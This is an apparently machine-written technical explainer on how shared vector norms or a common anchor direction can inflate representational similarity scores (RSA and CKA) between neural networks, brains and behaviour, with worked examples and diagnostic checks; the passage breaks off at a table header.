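# The Radial Confound in Representation Geometry: How One Norm or Anchor Direction Can Produce Apparent Similarity

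## What is compared, and what can go wrong

Representation geometry is the study of which things a system places close together internally and which it places far apart. The system may be an artificial neural network, a region of the brain, or a person who sorts pictures by similarity. Neuroscientists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers compare these arrangements to find out whether two systems organise the same things alike. They usually measure the distance between every pair of things in each system, then use a correlation to check whether pairs that are far apart in one are also far apart in the other. But if some things evoke a stronger overall response than others, and the same things evoke strong responses in both systems, the distances will tend to correlate even if the systems share nothing else.

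### Vectors and distances

An *item* is anything researchers compare in this way: a prompt, a word, an image, a persona (a character that a chat model can play) or a whole fine-tuned model. A neural network processes an item in a series of layers. At each layer, the item's activation vector is a list of numbers, one per artificial neuron. A language model has a separate vector for every position in the text, so the researcher has to choose a position as well as a layer. The counterpart in the brain is the activity pattern, which *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* defines as the vector of response amplitudes across measurement channels, such as the voxels of a brain scan.

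A vector has a length, or norm, and a direction. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so the vector A = (3, 4) has norm 5. B = (6, 8) points in the same direction as A but has norm 10. C = (4, −3) also has norm 5 but is at a right angle to A and B.

Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two vectors, ‖a − b‖. The Euclidean distance is 5 between A and B, 7.1 between A and C, and 11.2 between B and C. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors, 1 − a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖). It ignores length, so A and B are 0 apart, and C is 1 away from both. Correlation distance is one minus the Pearson correlation between the entries of the two vectors, which equals the cosine distance after subtracting each vector's mean from its entries. The vectors (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) have a correlation distance of 0 and a cosine distance of 0.05.

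These distances are more closely related than they look. *COMPASS 2.0* (2026), which applies the same methods to self-reported symptoms, relies on the fact that correlation distance is half the squared Euclidean distance between two standardised patterns. Choosing among the three distances therefore mostly means choosing what to remove from the vectors before measuring. *THINGSvision*, a Python toolbox for extracting activations, lets the user choose any of them.

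*Centring*, which is easy to confuse with correlation distance, means subtracting the mean activation vector over all items from each item's vector. This removes each neuron's average across items, whereas correlation distance removes each item's average across neurons.

### Comparing two systems

A distance matrix is the table of distances between all pairs of items in one system. With n items it has n(n − 1)/2 distinct entries, which is 3 for A, B and C and about 12.5 million for 5,000 words.

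Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the entries of two such tables built on the same items:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\mathrm{corr}\big(\{d_X(i,j)\}_{i<j},\ \{d_Y(i,j)\}_{i<j}\big)$$

Here d_X(i, j) is the distance between items i and j in system X. The correlation may be Pearson's, which uses the distances themselves, or Spearman's, which uses only their order. Suppose a person rates the dissimilarity of A and B as 1, of A and C as 2, and of B and C as 9. The Spearman correlation between these ratings and the Euclidean distances above is 1, and the Pearson correlation is 0.98.

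Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced the method to neuroscience in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) because nobody knows which voxel in a brain corresponds to which unit in a computational model, or to which voxel in another brain. Comparing distances between items does not require this mapping, so an analyst can compare systems of different kinds or with different numbers of units.

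Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from inner products instead of distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought it into the comparison of neural networks. Let X and Y be the two tables of activations, with one row per item and one column per neuron, after centring. Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}=\frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}}$$

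where K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ hold the inner products between items, and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The right-hand form is a cosine between two tables, and it runs from 0 to 1. For a small case, take two systems with one neuron each. The first responds to three items with 1, 2 and 3, the second with 0, 0 and 3. Centring gives (−1, 0, 1) and (−1, −1, 2), and CKA is 3² / (2 × 6) = 0.75, the square of the ordinary correlation between the two neurons. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, note that RSA on Euclidean distances becomes equivalent to CKA with one extra centring step, so a weakness in one is likely to turn up in the other.

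A measure is *invariant* to a change if the change leaves the score alone. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, survey dozens of measures on this basis. For the ones that matter here, the effects of changing one of the two systems are these:

| Measure | Rotate all items together | Add one vector to all items | Multiply all items by one factor | Multiply each item by its own factor |
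|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, Euclidean distance | no effect | no effect | no effect | score changes |
| RSA, cosine distance | no effect | score changes | no effect | no effect |
| RSA, correlation distance | score changes | score changes, unless the vector's entries are all equal | no effect | no effect |
| Linear CKA | no effect | no effect | no effect | score changes |

The last column concerns norms, which can affect both Euclidean RSA and CKA. None of the four measures is invariant to stretching some neurons more than others. Kornblith and his co-authors considered this desirable. They proved that a measure invariant to every invertible linear transformation cannot distinguish any two full-rank sets of activations once there are at least as many neurons as items. They also observed that networks with different random starting weights develop similar large components, and took this as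 a sign that scale carries information. The drawback is that a few strongly scaled features can determine the score. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) adds that because raw RSA and raw CKA respond to unequal scaling and to duplicated features, two networks can match exactly in the theory's weaker sense and still get a low score.

### The inference, and one study that makes it

From a high score researchers infer that the two systems share a geometry. The inference has three common uses.

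Researchers compare models with each other to test whether networks that differ in design or training data converge on the same organisation. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) examines the claim that they do, using RSA among other measures. On a smaller scale, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) correlates the 21 × 21 tables that different language models produce for 21 emotions.

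Researchers compare models with brains to judge which model better accounts for a capacity such as vision. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) compares embeddings of image captions with brain responses to the images, using cosine distances and Spearman correlation, separately for each participant and each model layer. Errors in such comparisons can also make a model look less similar to the brain than it is. Kang and colleagues show that recording too few neurons pushes CKA below its true value.

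The third use compares activations with behaviour. The MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, points out that one can also build a distance matrix from behavioural data, such as explicit dissimilarity judgements, how often people confuse two items, or reaction times.

*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) asks a question of this third kind, namely how much of a language model's internal arrangement of words an outsider can recover from its answers alone. The question is worth asking because users of closed models see only the answers. The study tested eight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,000 common English nouns. In a forced-choice task, the model was given a cue word with 16 candidates and picked the two most closely related, over 313 trials per cue, until every other noun had appeared once as a candidate. In a free-association task,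 it produced five words of its own, 126 times per cue. The researchers counted cues as similar if they drew similar responses, then correlated these behavioural similarities with the cosine similarities between the models' activation vectors, layer by layer.

Averaged over models, layers and ways of presenting the word, the correlation was .43 for forced choice and .18 for free association. It was .20 for similarities from FastText, an older set of word vectors, and .11 for those from BERT, an early language model. A model's internal arrangement correlated most strongly with the average arrangement in the other seven models, at .74.

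A correlation of .43 might still reflect only what any source of word meanings would supply, so the team ran a stricter test. They split the vocabulary into 80% training words and 20% test words, and fitted a regression to predict the internal similarity of each word pair from FastText, BERT and the seven-model consensus. On pairs of unseen words, this baseline explained 56.9% of the variance. Adding forced-choice behaviour raised the figure by 2.2 percentage points on average, and adding free association raised it by 0.2. The gains are small, but the consensus in the baseline already contains most of what language models have in common, including any simple property of words that all of them encode.

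Two further results bear on whether one number per word could be responsible. Word frequency is an obvious candidate, since it might shape both answers and activations. The forced-choice correlation was .37 within the least frequent third of the nouns, .44 within the middle third and .47 within the most frequent, so coarse differences in frequency cannot account for it. Centring mattered much more. The team centred the activations because vectors in language models tend to lie in a narrow cone, and their shared direction can dominate cosine similarity. Without centring, the headline gain from forced choice fell from 2.2 points to 0.4, though it remained positive for all eight models.

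### One number per item

We describe items relative to an *anchor*, which may be the origin of the activation space, the mean activation, the activation for a neutral prompt, or a chat model's default persona. An item's *radial coordinate* is its distance from the anchor, or how far it lies along a direction that the anchor defines. Its *angular part* is its direction, ignoring its norm. A *radial confound* is agreement between two distance matrices that comes from a shared radial coordinate and not from any other shared structure.

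The problem has no settled name, so "radial confound" is a label of convenience. Neuroscientists describe it in terms of response amplitude or the mean profile. Language model researchers write about anisotropy, the crowding of vectors into a cone that led Schiekiera's team to centre them, or about rogue dimensions. The term "rogue dimensions" comes from *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), which traced most of the variability in similarity between words in context to between one and five dimensions; in many cases, deleting just one completely changed which pairs came out as similar. Other researchers attribute the problem to a dominant principal component, a direction along which the items vary far more than along any other. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) reported long runs of layers with very high CKA between them, and found that removing the first principal component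 nearly eliminated the pattern.

These names cover two situations. In the norm version, items differ in length, the anchor is the origin, and no common direction is needed. For example, if three items have norms 1, 2 and 10, the first two are at most 3 apart and the third is at least 8 from either, whatever their directions. Any two systems that share these norms will therefore have the same closest pair, even if every angle differs. Unit normalisation, which divides each vector by its norm, removes this effect, and so does switching to cosine distance.

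In the anchor version, every item contains a different amount of one common direction. In the vectors (1, 1, 0, 0), (5, 0, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 0, 1), the first entry is that amount. The other three entries hold what is specific to each item, and these parts are mutually perpendicular, so they are equally dissimilar. Yet the cosine distance between the second and third items is only 0.02, while the first is about 0.3 from both. Unit normalisation doesn't change this, because cosine distance already normalises the vectors. Centring subtracts the average amount of the common direction but leaves the differences, so the first and third items then have a cosine of −0.98, which makes them almost exact opposites. Deleting the common direction works in this example, but it would do little for the norm version, where the differences in length run along many directions at once.

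Real networks often show both together. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) re-examined the runs of similar layers in image classifiers and found that a small group of images produced them. These images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another with the same design but different starting weights. Their activation vectors were much longer than the median and pointed in similar directions, so across images the norm correlated strongly with the position on the first principal component. Leaving out the most extreme 10% of images removed the pattern in all three networks tested, and 1% was enough in one of them. Using cosine similarity, which discards norms, weakened the pattern but did not remove it.

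The favoured background differed between the two networks, so the dominant component that made layers within each network look similar also made the networks look different from each other. A radial coordinate inflates a similarity score when the systems share it, and can hide anything they have in common when they don't.

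## How one number per item makes two distance matrices agree

The Euclidean distance between two items depends on the lengths of their vectors and on the angle between them. With norms n_i and n_j and angle θ_ij, the law of cosines gives

$$\|x_i-x_j\|^2=n_i^2+n_j^2-2n_in_j\cos\theta_{ij}=(n_i-n_j)^2+2n_in_j(1-\cos\theta_{ij})$$

A = (3, 4) and B = (6, 8) point the same way, so only the term (n_i − n_j)² is nonzero, and the squared distance is (10 − 5)² = 25. A and C = (4, −3) have equal norms and lie at a right angle, so only the other term is nonzero, and the squared distance is 2 × 5 × 5 = 50.

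Both terms on the right-hand side depend on the norms, so the second term does not measure direction alone. An angle of 60° adds 1 to the squared distance between two vectors of norm 1, and 100 to that between two vectors of norm 10. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) applies this identity to image-recognition networks and brain scans, and keeps the weighted term 2n_i n_j(1 − cos θ_ij) separate from the plain cosine distance for this reason. The two correlated at only 0.63 to 0.75 in that data. A researcher who wants to compare directions alone therefore has to use the cosine distance.

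### Same norms, unrelated directions

Unrelated vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for a layer of 4,096 neurons. When the cosine is close to 0, the squared distance is close to

$$\|x_i-x_j\|^2\approx n_i^2+n_j^2$$

and the directions have dropped out. Two systems that give the items the same norms will then have almost the same distance matrix, even if their directions have nothing to do with each other.

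The norms don't need to vary much for this. Let s be the standard deviation of the norms as a fraction of their mean, and suppose that both systems have the same norms and independent random directions. In units of the mean norm to the fourth power, the sums n_i² + n_j² have a variance of about 8s² over pairs, and the random angles add about 4/d in each system. The expected correlation between the two tables of squared distances is the shared part of the variance:

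$$r\approx\frac{2s^2}{2s^2+1/d}$$

With 4,096 dimensions and norms that vary by 5%, r is 0.95. This is a worst case, because real networks' activations spread over far fewer dimensions than there are neurons, so the angles between them vary more. With 100 dimensions, the same 5% variation gives an r of only 0.33, and norms have to vary by about 20% for r to reach 0.89.

Norms can produce a high score even when the directions in the two systems conflict, not just when they are unrelated. Four items are enough to show this. Their norms are 1, 2, 4 and 8 in both systems. In system X, items 1 and 2 have a cosine of 0.5, and so do items 3 and 4. In system Y, the pairs with a cosine of 0.5 are 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. All other cosines are 0.

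| Pair | n_i² + n_j² | Squared distance, X | Squared distance, Y | Cosine distance, X | Cosine distance, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1–3 | 17 | 17 | 13 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1–4 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 1 | 1 |
| 2–3 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 2–4 | 68 | 68 | 52 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3–4 | 80 | 48 | 80 | 0.5 | 1 |

The squared distances in X and Y have a Pearson correlation of 0.86 and a Spearman correlation of 0.77, and linear CKA is 0.89. Many researchers would report any of these as strong agreement. But X and Y disagree about direction. Their cosine distances correlate at −0.50, the lowest possible value when each system has two close pairs out of six and the other four are equally far apart.

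The sums of squared norms account for the high scores. They correlate at 0.92 with the squared distances in X and at 0.98 with those in Y, so an obvious remedy is to regress both tables on these sums. Plain Euclidean distances have a Pearson correlation of 0.92, which is higher than for squared distances, and the same Spearman correlation, because taking square roots preserves their order. Squaring the distances therefore doesn't explain the high scores.

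### A common direction under cosine distance

Cosine distance exposes the disagreement between X and Y because all that they share is norms. It fails when the shared number is the amount of a common direction that each item contains. Let u be a unit vector in that direction, and let each item, after unit normalisation, be

$$x_i=g_i\,u+\sqrt{1-g_i^2}\;e_i$$

Here g_i is the item's cosine with u, and e_i is a unit vector for whatever is specific to the item. If the specific parts are perpendicular to u and to each other, the cosine between items i and j is g_i g_j, and their distance is

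$$1-g_ig_j=(2-g_i-g_j)-(1-g_i)(1-g_j)$$

When g is near 1 for both items, the last product is tiny and the distance is close to 2 − g_i − g_j. Four items with g = 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 give these values:

| Pair | Cosine distance, 1 − g_i g_j | Sum form, 2 − g_i − g_j | Absolute difference of g_i and g_j |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.1 |
| 1–3 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.3 |
| 1–4 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.4 |
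| 2–3 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.2 |
| 2–4 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.3 |
| 3–4 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The approximation is off by 0.02 for the pair with the highest g and by 0.20 for the pair with the lowest, but it still correlates with the true distances at 0.99 over the six pairs. Cosine distance does not prevent the confound, because any two systems with these four values of g and with perpendicular remainders have identical cosine distances, even if their common directions and everything specific to the items differ.

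The larger g is, the more the common direction can outweigh real disagreement. The specific parts of two items enter their cosine with a weight of √((1 − g_i²)(1 − g_j²)), which is 0.26 for the first two items and 0.69 for the last two. Suppose the specific parts conflict as X and Y did, with a cosine of 0.5 between items 1 and 2 and between items 3 and 4 in one system, and between items 1 and 3 and between items 2 and 4 in the other. Distances computed from the specific parts alone would again correlate at −0.50. With the common direction included, the two tables of cosine distances correlate at +0.17. This correlation is weak, but it is positive even though the specific parts conflict, and larger values of g would raise it.

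### Sums, products and differences

The number that an item carries can enter its distances in different ways. For perpendicular vectors the squared Euclidean distance is a sum, n_i² + n_j². With a common direction the cosine distance contains a product, g_i g_j, which behaves much like a sum when g is high. A difference appears when the items lie along one line, at the points m + a_i u for some fixed m. Their Euclidean distances are then exactly

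$$\|x_i-x_j\|=|a_i-a_j|$$

Items come close to this when they vary almost entirely along one principal component. They also come close when their vectors all point the same way, because a cosine of 1 reduces the norm-angle identity to (n_i − n_j)².

Psychologists who compare people instead of stimuli choose deliberately between sums and differences, because the two describe different patterns of similarity. They take one questionnaire score per person, compute a value for each pair of people from their scores, and correlate those values with the similarity of the pairs' brain activity. *Trait-relevant movies amplify neuroticism-associated brain responses* uses both forms. Under its nearest-neighbour model, built from differences, two people with similar neuroticism scores should have similar brain activity wherever they fall on the scale. Under its "Anna Karenina" model, named after Tolstoy's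 remark about happy and unhappy families and built from the average of the two scores, high scorers should resemble each other more than low scorers do.

*A Neural Signature of the Bias Toward Self-Focus* uses only the average of a pair's two scores to test whether people with strong internalising tendencies (such as anxiety and low mood) are alike, on the grounds that the difference between two scores doesn't show where on the scale the pair falls. A third variant uses only the higher or the lower score. *Mapping neural activity patterns to contextualized fearful facial expressions* applied it to 30 people with scores for callous and unemotional traits. If low scorers are alike, the predicted dissimilarity is the higher of the two scores, and if high scorers are alike, it is one minus the lower score.

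Both the norm and anchor versions of the radial confound follow the Anna Karenina pattern. Short vectors lie near the origin and so near one another, while long vectors point in different directions and lie far apart. Under cosine distance, items with a high g cluster around the common direction, and items with a low g differ from it and from each other.

A difference matrix can miss this pattern. For the four items with g = 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the absolute differences in g correlate with the true cosine distances at only 0.17, and with the sum form at exactly 0. Items 3 and 4, for example, have similar values of g but are the furthest apart of any pair, because neither has much of the common direction. Leutenegger found the same problem with synthetic activity patterns. When he added a common profile to patterns of varying amplitude, the correlation distances followed the sum form more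 closely as the profile grew stronger. The difference form did not capture this effect, and controlling for the difference form did not remove an effect that came from amplitude alone.

Sums and differences correlate more strongly when a few items have very large values, because a pair that includes one of these items has both a large sum and a large difference. For the norms 1, 2, 4 and 8, the sums n_i + n_j and the differences |n_i − n_j| correlate at 0.73. If the values are spread symmetrically around their mean, the expected correlation is 0.

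The two forms also give different results when the number runs in opposite directions in the two systems. Reversing the sign of every a_i leaves |a_i − a_j| unchanged, so two systems that place the items along a line in opposite order still agree perfectly. With a sum, the same reversal changes the correlation from 1 to −1.

### A baseline that every item shares

Researchers often subtract a reference vector b from every item before comparing the items. They may subtract the default persona's activation from each persona's activation, or the original model's weights from those of each fine-tuned model. This subtraction doesn't change Euclidean distances, but it can create cosine similarity where there was none.

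Suppose the items x_i and the baseline b are independent random vectors in d dimensions, with mean zero and variance σ² in every entry. Multiplying out the inner product of two difference vectors gives four terms, and three of them average zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_i-b)\cdot(x_j-b)\big]=\mathbb{E}\|b\|^2=d\sigma^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}\|x_i-b\|^2=2d\sigma^2$$

The expected cosine is therefore about dσ² / 2dσ² = 0.5. Unrelated items appear to have shifted in broadly the same direction only because they share the noise in b. Averaging m independent measurements of the baseline reduces this cosine to 1/(m + 1), so reducing it to 0.1 takes nine measurements.

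A cosine of 0.5 for every pair cannot make two distance matrices correlate, because a constant has no variance. The trouble starts when the items differ in norm. If the items and the baseline are all perpendicular to each other, the cosine between two difference vectors is

$$\cos_{ij}=g_ig_j,\qquad g_i=\frac{\|b\|}{\sqrt{n_i^2+\|b\|^2}}$$

This is the product form again, with the baseline as the common direction. Four perpendicular items with norms 1, 2, 4 and 8 all have cosine distances of 1 from each other, whatever their norms. Subtracting a baseline with norm 2 gives g values of 0.89, 0.71, 0.45 and 0.24, and cosine distances that run from 0.37 for items 1 and 2 to 0.89 for items 3 and 4. The subtraction therefore makes the distances depend on the norms, even if someone switched to cosine distance to remove their effect. A second system with the same norms and a baseline of the same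 length will have identical cosine distances, even if both its items and its baseline point in different directions.

### Why centring does not protect CKA

Double centring should remove some of these patterns, such as the n_i² + n_j² terms in a squared distance. It subtracts the row mean and the column mean from each entry, then adds back the mean of the whole table. Linear CKA includes this step, but its value was still 0.89 in the four-item example. The relation between RSA and CKA explains why.

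The equivalence of CKA and RSA with centring, which Kang and colleagues cite, comes from Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*. The argument takes only a few lines of algebra. Let K be the table of inner products, k the column of squared norms on its diagonal, **1** a column of ones, and C the matrix that performs the centring. The table of squared Euclidean distances is

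$$D=k\mathbf{1}^\top+\mathbf{1}k^\top-2K$$

The table k**1**ᵀ is constant along each row and **1**kᵀ along each column, so centring on both sides wipes them out:

$$CDC=-2\,CKC$$

The factor −2 appears in both systems and cancels in the cosine between their tables, which is linear CKA. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) extends the result to non-linear kernels, where CKA matches a version of RSA that flattens out large distances.

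The equivalence between RSA and CKA is exact when squared distances are double-centred and compared by cosine over the whole matrix, including the diagonal. RSA as commonly used meets few of these conditions. Pearson correlation subtracts a single mean over all pairs instead of row and column means. Spearman correlation replaces the distances with ranks, a case Williams set aside as hard to analyse. In the four-item example, the cosine between the squared distances is 0.95 without centring and 0.89 with it, while the Pearson correlation is 0.86. According to *Contravariance Theory*, RSA and CKA agree when two systems are close to a perfect match, but they can still diverge after standardisation removes scale differences and duplicated features.

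Williams's case for centring rests on an example with three items, in which CKA is 0 but the cosine between uncentred distance tables is about 1/3. One neuron per system reproduces this if the first responds to the items with 0, 0 and 3, and the second with 0, 2 and 1. The responses are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0. The squared distances are 0, 9, 9 and 4, 1, 1, and their cosine is 18/54, or 1/3. Distances are never negative, so the uncentred cosine between two such tables is biased upward. The Pearson correlation between the same distances is −1, so the three measures range from perfect opposition to some similarity for the same two neurons.

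Centring removes that bonus, but not the norms. It cancels the terms n_i² + n_j² but keeps K, which has every squared norm on its diagonal. If all the items are perpendicular, K is zero off the diagonal, and two systems with the same norms have a CKA of exactly 1. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) point out in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* that the distances can still be reconstructed from the centred table of inner products.

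Centring moves the anchor from the origin to the mean, so the diagonal now holds each item's squared distance from the mean. In the four-item example, these entries are 7.4, 8.9, 7.4 and 31.4 for X, and 6.1, 4.6, 13.6 and 34.6 for Y. Item 4 is far from the mean in both, and the product of its two diagonal entries makes up 56% of the numerator of CKA. The products for all four items together make up 65%.

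The diagonal can inflate CKA even when the systems do not share a pattern of norms. If there are many more neurons than items, random vectors are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so every system's table approaches the same multiple of the identity matrix. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for two random matrices with N items and with P₁ and P₂ features, which simplifies to

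$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{N+1}{P_1}\right)\left(1+\frac{N+1}{P_2}\right)}}$$

For 1,024 items this gives 0.50 with 1,024 features on each side, and 0.996 with 250,000. The team then compared two image-recognition networks with recordings of people looking at the same pictures. Shuffling the pictures in the brain data lowered CKA only slightly for fMRI and not at all for MEG, which records magnetic fields outside the head. Matching norms cannot explain these scores, because shuffling would have broken the match. The scores reflect the number of features and the general structure of brain data.

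Noise can raise the score for the same reason. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding noise of equal strength in all directions to a language model's activations increased standard CKA. When activations have many dimensions, such noise adds about the same amount to every diagonal entry and very little to the other entries.

The remedy is to leave the diagonal out. Debiased CKA sets the diagonals of K and L to zero, giving K₀ and L₀, and replaces the plain sum of products with the following expression, as *MIRCID* (2026), a study of how drugs act, writes it for n items:

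$$h(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(K_0L_0)+\frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top K_0\mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top L_0\mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2\,\mathbf{1}^\top K_0L_0\mathbf{1}}{n-2}\right]$$

The score is h(K, L) / √(h(K, K) h(L, L)), and it can be negative. In the four-item example, every pair has a zero inner product in at least one system, so the trace is 0. The entries of K₀ sum to 34, those of L₀ sum to 20, and **1**ᵀK₀L₀**1** is 170, so h(K, L) = (0 + 113.3 − 170)/4 = −14.2. Dividing by √(48.2 × 16.7) gives −0.50. Changing only the treatment of the diagonal has moved CKA from 0.89 to −0.50. With four items, each corrected table has only two free numbers, so the exact value means little, but the sign is right.

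In Murphy's comparisons, the debiased score was zero for random and shuffled data and slightly positive for correctly matched fMRI recordings, but not for MEG. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) cautions against relying too much on the zeros for random matrices, because the correction accounts for the limited number of stimuli sampled but not the limited number of neurons. With real data, the debiased score still depends on how many neurons one records.

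Nor does leaving out the diagonal help against a common direction. If each item contains an amount a_i of it, the products a_i a_j fill the entries off the diagonal, and double centring removes sums, not products. Kang and colleagues write CKA in a form that shows how much one such direction can contribute:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sum_i\sum_a\frac{\lambda_i\,\mu_a}{\sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_b\mu_b^2}}\;\langle u_i,w_a\rangle^2$$

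Here λ_i is proportional to the variance along the i-th principal component of X, and u_i lists the items' positions on that component, scaled to length one. μ_a and w_a are the same quantities for Y. CKA weights each overlap between two components by the product of their variances. Suppose each system has one component with variance 10 and nine with variance 1, and the two systems share only the large one. That component holds 53% of each system's variance, yet CKA is 100/109, or 0.92.

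CKA is also sensitive to large components in brain data, even when debiased. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) used debiased CKA to repeat an RSA of brain activity during scene viewing. Compared with RSA, CKA gave higher scores to a region in the lateral occipitotemporal cortex and lower scores to early visual areas. The study attributes this to dominant low-dimensional components. The two measures still correlated at 0.91 across brain areas. Agreement between RSA and CKA is weak evidence against a radial confound because one strong shared direction can raise both.

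A large component that only one system has lowers the similarity score instead. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, wanted to train networks that solve a task differently from a reference network, and considered penalising similarity to it. They found that a network can satisfy a penalty on CKA or RSA while keeping a copy of the reference solution in a few dimensions. It fills the others with activity irrelevant to the task, which drives either score as close to 0 as one likes. By Kang's formula, if both systems contain the same component with variance 1, and one also has an unrelated component with variance 10, CKA falls from 1 to 0.10, although the shared component is unchanged.

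## Checking whether one direction dominates

Seven checks can show whether one number per item could account for a high similarity score. Each check covers both systems and uses the same items, layer and token position as the comparison, because changing any of these can change the results. None has an agreed cut-off, so the last check builds a comparison value from the data.

### Norms and the first principal component

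The simplest check is to measure the relative spread of the norms by dividing their standard deviation by their mean. A wide spread can inflate the score only if the norms also correlate between the two systems. The ratio of the largest norm to the median is also worth reporting, because a few extreme items can affect the score more than all the variation among the rest.

The choice of anchor affects this check. If every activation contains the same large vector, the norms look nearly equal when measured from the origin, even if some items lie ten times as far from the mean as others. Euclidean RSA and CKA are unaffected by such a vector, so measuring norms from the mean is better for them.

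The next check is the first principal component's share of the variance. With n items there are at most n − 1 components, so this share is at least 1/(n − 1), which is 33% for four items and 5% for 21. A share far above this minimum means one direction accounts for much of the distance between items. In the four-item systems X and Y, which have the same norms but conflicting directions, the shares are 80% and 81%.

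A component can dominate CKA with only a modest share of the variance. Suppose that in each of two systems, the first component accounts for 20% of the variance and 50 equal components account for the rest. If the systems have only the first component in common, their CKA is 0.76.

Correlating the norms with the items' positions on the first component shows whether the spread in norms and the large component have the same source. For X and Y, the correlations are 0.98 and 0.85, using norms measured from the origin. Item 4's vector is so long that it shifts the component towards its own direction, so one component can dominate even if the items don't all share a direction. If the correlation is weak but the component is large, the items may form two groups on opposite sides of the mean, at similar distances from it. If the norms vary widely but no component is large, the differences in length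 are spread across many directions.

In the image classifiers that Nguyen and colleagues studied, the first component was large and correlated strongly with the norms. A histogram of the images' positions on the component had two peaks, and some images lay orders of magnitude beyond the median. In random batches of 128 images, 14 were extreme in a wide network and 2 in a deep one. To test whether background colour was responsible, the team filled a whole image with the colour of an extreme image's corner pixel. The plain image produced a longer activation vector than the original. In a network whose extreme images had blue backgrounds, a plain blue image had this effect but a plain white one did not.

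Both this study and the earlier *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* used debiased CKA, which leaves out the diagonal, and still found the long runs of similar layers. The earlier study found them mainly in networks that were large relative to their training data. With fewer training images, the runs appeared in narrower networks too.

Nguyen's team later trained networks with a penalty on any first component that held more than 20% of a layer's variance. The runs of similar layers disappeared, and accuracy did not fall. Networks with different starting weights also became more similar to each other, as expected if their dominant components had been hiding agreement. But the penalty may also have changed what the networks learned, so this evidence is indirect.

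### The mean vector and single coordinates

Principal component analysis starts by centring the data, which removes whatever is constant across items. That constant part still affects cosine distance between uncentred vectors, so the check for this measure is to compute each item's cosine with the mean vector instead.

The average of these cosines shows how strong the common direction is. For vectors of length one, the average cosine over all pairs, counting each item with itself, is the square of the average cosine with the mean. An average cosine of 0.9 with the mean therefore gives a pairwise average of 0.81. A high average inflates the score only if the cosines with the mean also vary between items, and vary in the same way in both systems.

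In a small set, an item's cosine with the mean can be misleading, because the item is part of the mean. Four perpendicular items of equal length each have a cosine of 0.5 with their mean, although they share no direction. If their norms are 1, 2, 4 and 8, the cosines run from 0.11 to 0.87, because the longest item dominates the mean. Normalising the vectors first, and comparing each item with the mean of the others, avoids both problems.

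Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, measured the mean activation vector in Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. Its norm was 33% to 44% of the average activation norm over most of the network's depth. This ratio equals the average cosine between the activations and their mean, weighted by activation norm. In a copy of the network with random weights, the ratio was higher, rising from 54% in early layers to 78% in late ones. A strong common direction can therefore arise without training, so comparisons that involve untrained networks also need this check.

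Tuomi also found that the mean direction depends on the text. After the network's own normalisation step, the mean for ordinary prose had a cosine of 0.97 to 0.98 with the mean for other prose, but 0.76 to 0.84 with the mean for code. For input that repeated a single token, the cosine was close to 0. Researchers should therefore compute the mean from the items they are comparing, or from very similar text.

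Sometimes the common direction lies almost entirely along one coordinate, that is, one entry of the activation vector. A cosine is a sum over coordinates, so it is easy to see how much each one adds:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

*All Bark and No Bite* averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and divided it by the average cosine. To find out whether the large terms also determined which pairs were similar, the study deleted the coordinates with the largest contributions, recomputed the cosines, and measured how much of the variance in the original cosines the new ones explained. These are the results for the layer with the highest average cosine in each of four language models, all with 768 coordinates per layer:

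| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | Variance explained after deleting one coordinate | After deleting three |
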